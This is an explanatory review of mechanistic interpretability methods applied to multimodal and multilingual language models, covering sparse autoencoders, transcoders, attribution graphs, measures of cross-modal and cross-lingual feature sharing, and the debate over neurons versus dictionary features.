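# Mechanistic interpretability of multimodal and multilingual language models: linking features across images, text and languages

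## Features, visual tokens and many languages in one model

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network computes in terms of its internal parts. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models reading English text, but current models also read images and many other languages. Such a model can name the animal in a photograph of a dog and translate "dog" into French as "chien". These abilities don't reveal whether the model uses one internal representation of dogs for the photograph and both words, or several that it converts between. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the models work and of the tools for looking inside them.

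### The residual stream

Almost all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one (a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in Google's Gemma 3 4B). A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can include information from the vector at "dog". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes the vector at each position separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

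Neither part overwrites what it receives. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here *h* runs over the attention heads, which work in parallel and also read the vectors at earlier positions. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Every later component reads from it, so it is the natural place to look for any representation that a picture and a word share.

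### Features, and why single neurons are a poor guide to them

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that stands for one concept or property. When the activation vector at some position has a large component along the "dog" direction, the model is representing a dog there. The idea that models store concepts as directions is a well-supported hypothesis, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

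A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because overlapping features interfere only when they are active together, which is then rare.

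Researchers disagree about how poorly neurons serve as units of analysis. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with all the neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as learned features do, and they traced computations through neurons directly. Both results can hold, because a computation may pass through few neurons even if none of them has a clear meaning.

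### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, researchers need a way to pull them apart. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

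The vector *x* is the model's activation, and *f(x)* has one entry per feature, usually many times more entries than *x* has. The function σ keeps those entries from going negative. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction, and the columns together make up the dictionary. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

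The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes total feature activity, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between the two. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

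Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every entry below a learned threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used JumpReLU autoencoders for a public set of dictionaries covering every layer of the Gemma 3 models. These design choices determine how many features count as active on a given input, so they affect any comparison of the features active on two inputs.

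### From features to circuits

An SAE describes a state of the model without explaining how the model got there. A transcoder goes a step further. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's *output*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

where *z(x)* holds the feature activations. Dunefsky and colleagues stress that the training objective is the only difference. They also checked whether it costs anything in readability, by inspecting 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

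What the change buys is a simple account of how one feature drives another. Within one token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature *i* to a later feature *j* is

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

with *d* for a decoder direction and *e* for an encoder direction. The first factor depends on the prompt. The second depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it once and for all.

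Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea to whole prompts. They replaced a model's MLPs with transcoders whose features can write to all later layers, then froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took on one prompt. Freezing these makes every direct effect between features linear. The researchers could then build an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output on that prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and a set of error nodes for what the transcoders failed to reproduce. Because the full graph can have millions of edges, the researchers prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

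For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a path in the graph for this prompt from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had a shorter path directly from Dallas to Austin.

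Such graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added a way to explain the patterns in terms of features. The graphs also describe a replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

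### Patching and steering

Researchers test a graph by intervening in the original model. In activation patching, they copy an internal state from one run into another and watch what changes. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features that became active. In the Dallas run, they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They patched only chosen features, whereas other experiments copy the entire vector at a position, which carries over much more than one concept.

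Steering needs no second run. The researcher picks a direction and adds to it, or changes the activation along it:

$$x \leftarrow x + (v - z_i)\, d_i$$

where *v* is the strength the researcher wants and *z* the strength the feature had. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The experiment shows that the direction affects the output, and the size of the push is worth remembering: ten times the maximum is a state the model would never reach unaided.

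### Two ways to connect images and text

Vision-language models come in two kinds. A joint embedding model such as CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its whole input into a single vector. Training moves an image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Images and text therefore share one space, though they usually occupy separate regions of it, which is known as the modality gap. In SigLIP 2, a recent example, the image and text networks each have about 400 million parameters and were trained on 40 billion image–text examples, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026). Joint embedding models can match images with captions but don't generate text.

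A generative vision-language model is a language model that receives an image as a series of vectors and answers in text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, distinguish two common ways of joining the image network to the language model. One is a projection that converts image vectors into the language model's format, and the other is extra attention layers that give the language model access to the image.

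Gemma 3 takes the first route. Its image encoder is a version of SigLIP with about 417 million parameters, which the 4B, 12B and 27B models share (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). The encoder resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches with one vector each. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection brings the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's width, and the language model processes these visual tokens in the same residual stream as the text. *PaliGemma* (2024), an earlier Google model of similar design, passes on all 4,096 vectors at that image size, 16 times as many.

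A text token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and gets its starting vector from a table, whereas a visual token can be any vector and need not lie near the vector of any word. Each of the 256 visual tokens corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but the encoder's attention has already mixed in information from elsewhere in the picture. This makes features harder to interpret. When a feature fires on a text token, the researcher can read the token, but for a visual token there is only a region of the image to look at, and the feature may not be responding to that region. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B. They also mapped where the encoder was attending and found that the maps sometimes missed the relevant region.

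SigLIP, Gemma 3's image encoder, learned from images paired with captions, and Google kept it frozen while training the language model. Any link found inside Gemma 3 between images of dogs and the word "dog" may therefore come partly from the encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives image budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder and takes in patches of pixels directly, so the language model has to learn the link itself.

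### One tokenizer for every language

A single tokenizer converts text in any language into tokens. Its vocabulary consists of the strings that occur most often in a sample of text, up to a fixed limit. Common English words usually have their own entries. The tokenizer splits rarer words into fragments, or into raw bytes where no fragment fits. Georgian and Telugu letters take three bytes each in UTF-8, the standard encoding, so in the worst case one letter becomes three tokens.

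Ahia and colleagues, in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), found that ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time used up to five times as many tokens for Telugu and Georgian as for languages in Latin script to express the same content. They suspected that the tokenizer had been trained mostly on Latin-script text, above all English, but could not check because OpenAI had not published the details. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) reviews other work from 2023 that found two- to fifteen-fold differences between languages.

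Vocabularies have grown since then. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers across 100 natural languages, lists 50,257 entries for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 262,145 for Gemma 3. Larger vocabularies have more room for other languages, and Google describes Gemma 3's tokenizer as better balanced for non-English text. Some models avoid the problem by taking characters or bytes directly as input, but this makes their sequences longer.

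A word split into several tokens is harder to interpret because the model has to reassemble it first, and there is no single position where its meaning must appear. Lindsey and colleagues saw this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the French word "contraire" ("opposite"), which arrives as several tokens and then activates features that also respond to other languages. A researcher comparing an English word with its Georgian translation has to choose which Georgian tokens to examine, and in which layer.

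### A dog, "dog" and "chien"

Two problems are involved in getting a model to use the same feature for a picture of a dog, the word "dog" and the word "chien". The first is linking the two words across languages. Both come from the same vocabulary table, and the model learned both by predicting text. The second is linking the picture to either word across modalities. Their representations start out much more different, since the picture is 256 vectors from a separate network and each word is one or a few vectors from the table. A model could solve one problem and not the other, for instance by using one feature for both words and a second for the picture.

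When a search finds no shared dog feature, the cause may also be the dictionary rather than the model. McDougall and colleagues trained their dictionary on text alone, so nothing in its training would have led it to include a direction that Gemma 3 uses only for pictures of dogs. Liao and colleagues trained one dictionary on both image patches and text tokens in the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. The ordinary version still gave much less coherent features for images than for text. In one middle layer, image features scored 0.492 and text features 0.869 on a measure of how consistently a feature represents one concept.

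The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from a dictionary trained only on text, but it also fired on pictures of the bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, for the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. So for this one concept, the model has a feature that connects text with images and one language with another. But Templeton and colleagues chose this feature because its meaning was clear, and they had trouble measuring how reliably any feature fires on everything that fits its label. A dog feature that responded to "dog", "chien" and only one dog photograph in ten could look just as convincing as one that responded to every photograph, if researchers checked only a handful of examples.

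## What it means for two features to be the same

Researchers who report that a model uses one dog feature for a photograph, "dog" and "chien" can mean at least five different things.

| What the cases have in common | How researchers check |
|---|---|
| Direction: the model adds parallel vectors to its activations | Cosine similarity between the vectors |
| Dictionary unit: the same dictionary entry, or the same neuron, is active | Lists of active units |
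| Content: the feature fires when a dog is present, in whatever form | Activation statistics over many inputs |
| Position in a circuit: the feature takes the same step between input and answer | Attribution graphs |
| Causal effect: changing the feature changes the output in the same way | Patching and steering |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Several of these properties often occur together, but any one can hold without the others.

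Two features can have nearly the same direction but differ in their inputs and effects. For example, a dictionary can have two entries with nearly parallel vectors, one active on pictures of dogs and the other on the word "dog". If one entry writes its vector in layer 3 and the other in layer 30, their effects can differ too, because only the early vector passes through the layers in between. This difference in effects may be small. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

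A shared unit is even weaker evidence that two features are the same. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector or subtract it. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on English recipes and strongly negative on French legal text. The neuron is active on both, but it pushes in opposite directions for unrelated reasons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can write to all later layers and has a separate decoder vector for each one, so it has no single direction (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*).

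Dictionary units also depend on the training run, and the less active ones are much less likely to reappear in another run. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five dictionaries of 4,096 units on the same SigLIP 2 activations, changing only the random seed. When they matched each unit with its best counterpart in another dictionary, the average similarity was 0.16. For the 512 most active units, which carried about 99% of the total activation, it was 0.92.

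Two features can activate on the same content but have different effects on the model. For example, two features might both activate on all French text, with one in an early layer that helps the model recognise words and one in a late layer that raises the scores of French tokens. Their activations would match almost perfectly, but suppressing the early feature would disrupt how the model processes French input, while suppressing the late one would make it less likely to produce French output.

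The "capital of the state containing Dallas" prompt illustrates the other two properties, position and effect. The Texas features in that prompt and the California features in the Oakland version hold the same position, between a city and a state capital, but they respond to different content and lead to different answers. The direct path from Dallas to "Austin" and the path through Texas both raise the score of "Austin", but the direct path skips the Texas step.

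Real units tend to be mixed cases. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" on two kinds of prompt, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The unit, direction and effect are the same in both cases, but the subjects have only the name in common.

### Measures of sharing

Activation statistics are the cheapest of these checks, since a researcher can compute them for every unit in a dictionary at once. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a modality score, which is the fraction of a feature's average activation that comes from images:

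$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, averaged separately over image inputs and text inputs. The score ranges from 0 for a feature that fires only on text to 1 for a feature that fires only on images. Mean activations of 0.30 on images and 0.02 on text give a score of 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94.

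A score of one half does not establish a shared meaning, because a feature that fired on pictures of dogs and on sentences about tax could have it too. To rule that out, researchers need matched inputs, such as an image with its own caption or a sentence with its translation. They can then compute a co-activation correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j] - \mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[z'_j]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}$$

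where $z_i$ is the activation of feature *i* on the image, $z'_j$ that of feature *j* on the caption, and the σ terms are their standard deviations. Setting *i* equal to *j* tests whether one feature tracks both members of a pair. With *i* and *j* different, a high correlation can reveal a modality split, in which one concept has an image feature and a separate text feature.

The bridge score, also from Papadimitriou and colleagues, looks for such pairs by combining co-activation with direction:

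$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The bridge score multiplies the two features' raw co-activation by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. The co-activation isn't corrected for chance, so features that fire often tend to score higher. For example, if an image feature fires at strength 0.5 on 10% of the pairs, and a text feature fires at 0.4 on exactly those pairs, their correlation is 1. With a cosine similarity of 0.6, their bridge score is 0.012. Two features with the same strengths that each fire on 90% of the pairs, independently of each other, have a correlation of zero. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.1, their bridge score is higher, at 0.016.

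Jaccard overlap compares two inputs instead of two features. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features that two texts activate, then

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sentences that activate 300 features each and share 200 of them have an overlap of 0.5, because 200 of the 400 distinct features are shared. This figure needs a baseline, since unrelated sentences also share features, such as those for punctuation. Its maximum is also below 1 when the sets differ in size. If a Georgian translation breaks into more tokens and activates 600 features against 300 for the English, the overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even if every English feature also fires on the Georgian.

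For more than two languages, the usual measure is entropy. Harrasse and colleagues count the text sequences in each language on which a feature fires at least once, and convert the counts to shares $p_l$ that add up to one. They then compute the entropy of these shares and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. With *L* languages, that gives

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature that fires in only one language has entropy 0, and one that fires equally in all of them has entropy 1. If a feature's activity is split 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5% across five languages, its entropy is about 0.78. If the split is 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1%, the entropy is about 0.14. Two languages account for 80% of the activity in the first case, even though an entropy of 0.78 seems close to fully shared.

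Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to neurons. Researchers use it to look for neurons that affect which language a model writes in. For each neuron, they estimate the probability that its activation is above zero in each language, rescale these probabilities to add up to one, and calculate their entropy. The neurons with the lowest entropy count as language-specific, provided they fire often enough in at least one language.

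### How unbalanced samples distort the scores

Raw activation counts are misleading when a sample has more text in one language than in another. A feature that fires on the same fraction of texts in all five languages should have an entropy of 1. But if the sample is 90% English and 2.5% each of the others, 90% of the feature's activations will be on English texts and its entropy will be 0.29. Conversely, a feature ten times as likely to fire on English as on any other language will have an entropy of 1 if the sample has a tenth as many English texts as texts in each other language.

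LAPE avoids this by working with probabilities within each language, and Harrasse and colleagues do so by using 600,000 sequences divided evenly among English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Neither method corrects for subject matter. If the Arabic texts are mostly news and the English ones mostly stories, a politics feature will look specific to Arabic.

The modality score has the same weakness. It averages images and text separately, so it doesn't depend on the number of each, but it still depends on their content. Suppose a feature has an activation of exactly 1 whenever an image shows a dog or a text mentions one, and 0 otherwise. If dogs appear in 30% of the images and 2% of the texts, the means are 0.30 and 0.02. The feature then scores 0.94, like an image feature, even though it responds identically to dogs in both. Using images with matched captions helps, but captions often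 leave out things that are in the picture.

Generative models add another problem because they receive an image as many vectors. In Gemma 3, a dog might occupy 10 of the 256 visual tokens, while the word "dog" is one token in a caption of ten. Averaged over tokens, the same ideal feature has a mean activation of 0.04 on the image and 0.10 on the caption. Its modality score is then 0.28, which makes it look like a text feature.

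The data used to train the dictionary also matters, because reweighting afterwards cannot recover a feature that the dictionary never learned and that therefore has no score. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained dictionaries on seven mixtures of image and text activations. The dominant modality strongly affected how many concepts of each kind the dictionaries recovered, though the most active concepts stayed fairly stable.

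### CLIP's multimodal neurons and the Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar neurons in CLIP. One fires for photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of the character and the word "spider", and another fires for Donald Trump.

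These experiments presented words to CLIP's image network as pictures, so the neurons connect images of things with images of writing. The results do not show that CLIP's separate text network represents Spider-Man in the same way. Goh and colleagues set that question aside as less interesting, because CLIP's training is designed to align the two networks.

Within the image network, the Trump neuron meets the test of shared content only at high activations. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

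Some evidence also points to a shared effect. OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that fires for piggy banks and for a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The dollar signs may also have activated other neurons, so this is weaker evidence than changing only the finance neuron would give.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a stronger case because it fired on actual text as well as on images. A sparse autoencoder entry has only one decoder vector, so the unit and the direction were the same for both text and images.

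The content that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature also varies with how strongly the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The strongest were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the feature is active, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security.

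Both descriptions can be right, and the difference between them affects the measures. A modality score averages activation strengths, so a few strong activations can dominate it. Language entropy and Jaccard overlap count every activation above the threshold equally, so they mostly reflect the weak ones. For this or a similar reason, Harrasse and colleagues compute their entropy both over the whole sample and over the 100 sequences that activate a feature most.

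The rated examples all came from the text used to train the dictionary, so the ratings don't cover images. The steering experiment showed that the feature can change what the model writes, but not that it has the same effect across modalities. To show that, researchers would have to suppress the feature while the model processes a photograph of the bridge, and check whether the model loses the same knowledge as it does with text.

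### Neurons or dictionary features?

Goh and colleagues studied neurons, while Templeton and colleagues studied dictionary features. Many researchers had made the same switch because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. In late 2026 a few groups argued for going back to neurons.

In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. On this account, much of what looks like a mixture is a neuron extending from one idea to a neighbouring one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself",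 which does not contain those letters.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron's role by its position in circuits. They traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%.

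Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs instead and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The "John" neuron fires on unrelated inputs, but it makes one consistent contribution. The sequel, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

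The three groups define a unit with one meaning differently. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes this point about the field in general, noting that a unit can fire on a coherent set of inputs and still play several causal roles, or play one causal role while firing on an incoherent set. These differing definitions make the neuron results hard to combine, though each result is evidence against the older view that neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

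The most direct reply to the sparsity result is inneratom-ai's (2026) LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which points out that the result came from a single model. The post measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed when allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron could still have one function, but a list of the neurons active on a token is very long, even if every entry is readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* gives older evidence against neurons, finding them a worse basis than principal components for explaining AlexNet, an early image classifier.

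Counting shared neurons instead of shared dictionary features would remove one source of error, because neurons are part of the model and their count does not depend on a dictionary's training data, random seed or size. In Gemma 3, the same neurons process visual tokens and words. Dictionary size affects the count of shared features even when the model stays the same, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before they get their own features. For example, suppose a dictionary has separate features for pictures of dogs and the word "dog", but the pictures and the word activate the same dog neuron. The dictionary count is then zero shared units out of two, and the neuron count is one out of one.

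But the measures would need to score the two poles of a neuron separately. A neuron that is positive only on English and negative only on French has an entropy of 0 for each pole alone, but 0.43 over five languages if a researcher pools the poles in equal shares. The measures would also need a cut-off for weak activations, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range. LAPE counts every value above zero, so it includes many activations with little influence.

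Researchers would also have to decide whether responding to equivalent phrases in two languages counts as one job or two. Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends partly on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and doubts that the choice matters much for interpretability. But it matters a good deal when deciding whether two features are the same. A neuron that responds to both an English idiom and its French equivalent is a clean, shared unit if the idioms count as one thing, and evidence of polysemanticity if they count as two.

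Some concepts may not have a neuron of their own. OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron or a clear combination of neurons for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information was encoded along a direction involving many neurons, or in some more complex form. Photographs and captions could share such a direction, and a count of shared neurons would miss it.

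## Why most of this research has used English text

Two reviews from early 2025 suggest that interpretability research has neglected multimodal models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) said that the vast majority of the work had covered just three families of models: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT (which fills in missing words) and text models based on GPT (which predicts the next word). It left open how far the findings apply to other models, and expected future frontier models to be multimodal by default. A month later, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) called multimodal models "comparatively underexplored".

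Researchers had studied image models, but rarely models that combine images with text. One of the three families consists of image models, and a well-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, comes from one of them. In their survey, Lin and colleagues left out models that both understand and generate images because they knew of no mechanistic studies of such models. They also described extracting the circuit for a particular task from a multimodal model as an open problem.

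Neither review measures how much research has neglected languages other than English. Sharkey and colleagues call for work on a broader range of architectures and modalities, but their section on this doesn't mention languages. No comparable survey supports the claim that English dominates, though the claim is plausible.

Later work has explored both images and other languages. The Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition conference held a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025). In 2026 Yang and colleagues extracted circuits from Gemma 3 4B for several tasks, including simple arithmetic on pictures of numbers, and Harrasse and colleagues traced features across five languages. But research on text is still well ahead. Yang and colleagues studied only one model and relied on human experts to draw the circuits, which they say made quantitative evaluation difficult.

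### What makes English text easier to study

One of the simplest tools for text models is the logit lens. It applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, which shows what token the model would predict if it stopped there. This works because the model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, which an image network doesn't have.

Joseph and Nanda (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, tried the logit lens on a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They used the classes as a makeshift vocabulary and applied the network's final step to each patch of the image. For a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the network labelled the cat patches "cat" and the toilet patches "toilet", even though it had been trained only to label whole images. But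 it labelled the centre of a green apple "bagel". A longer list of classes would not fully solve the problem because, as Joseph and Nanda point out, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

Generative vision-language models have a vocabulary, and researchers have applied the logit lens to them. But the lens can only return tokens, so it cannot describe textures or shapes well when they have no name. Lin and colleagues concluded that translating visual vectors into terms people can understand would require new methods.

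Yang and colleagues tried to find out which part of the picture each visual token drew on. They took the most focused attention heads in the last few layers of Gemma 3's image encoder and multiplied their averaged attention patterns together, layer by layer. The resulting maps were often hard to read, so they also collected extra pictures. When they couldn't interpret the features in a graph for a sea otter photograph, they ran the model on 30 more sea otter photographs to see when each feature fired.

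Text also makes causal experiments easier, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In the prompt about the state capital, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat also changes the pose, lighting and background, and patching between the two runs could transfer any of these differences. Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the neglect of multimodal models to the lack of effective ways to corrupt images for such experiments, and proposes a method called NOTICE for doing so.

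Yang and colleagues used photographs of Mars and Earth with the same prompt, "This is the planet". The photographs differ in colour and texture as well as subject. They reduced this problem by transferring only selected features, but that requires knowing which features to select. Translations raise a similar difficulty because they differ in length and word order, so there may be no matching position to patch into.

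Dictionaries also need suitable training data, and it isn't obvious what a balanced mixture would be. Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on 144,000 stretches of text, each 2,048 tokens long, and 216,000 images with captions or questions. Images appeared in 60% of the examples, but each supplied only 256 visual tokens, so these made up about 16% of all tokens, leaving aside the captions and questions. Researchers mixing languages must likewise choose whether to equalize tokens or content, because Georgian text takes more tokens than English text with the same content.

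To see whether the images helped, Yang and colleagues compared these transcoders with others trained on text alone. Their measure was the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the true output of the MLP, *ŷ* is the transcoder's approximation of it and *ȳ* is the average output. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. The transcoders trained on both images and text had lower scores in every layer, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that visual features make the model's representations easier to explain.

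This is weak evidence, because each set of transcoders was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Visual tokens may be easier to reconstruct than text, for example because neighbouring patches of sky look alike. Testing both sets on the same images and the same text would show whether the difference comes from the transcoders or from the data.

The last obstacles are labelling features and checking the labels. Researchers often have a language model label a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly. The labels are usually in English and can misdescribe features that respond to other languages. Checking them requires someone who reads those languages. An English speaker can quickly spot a bad label for an English feature, but Harrasse and colleagues studied five languages, including Arabic and Chinese, and few teams are likely to have readers of all five.

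### The cost of tracing circuits in Gemma 3 4B

Yang and colleagues give unusually detailed figures for the cost of their work. They used H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training transcoders for all 34 layers | About 60 hours on 8 H100s |
| Computing one attribution graph | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Finding what activates about 1,000 features in one graph | 20 H100-hours |
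| Making attention maps for 28,000 images | About 2 hours on one H100, and about 2 TB of storage |

Training the transcoders takes about 480 GPU-hours but only has to be done once. Finding out what the features in a graph respond to takes 60 times as much computing as making the graph. For 24 graphs of this size, this step would take as much computing as training the transcoders, unless the graphs shared many features.

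Tools for text models usually do this work in advance for every feature. Yang and colleagues' transcoders have 64 features for each of the model's 2,560 dimensions, which makes about 5.6 million features across the 34 layers. At 20 hours per thousand, all of them would take more than 100,000 GPU-hours, though processing many features together might reduce this. The team therefore analysed only the features that appeared in a given graph. The attention maps take up so much space because each image needs one for each of its 256 visual tokens, which makes about 7 million maps in all.

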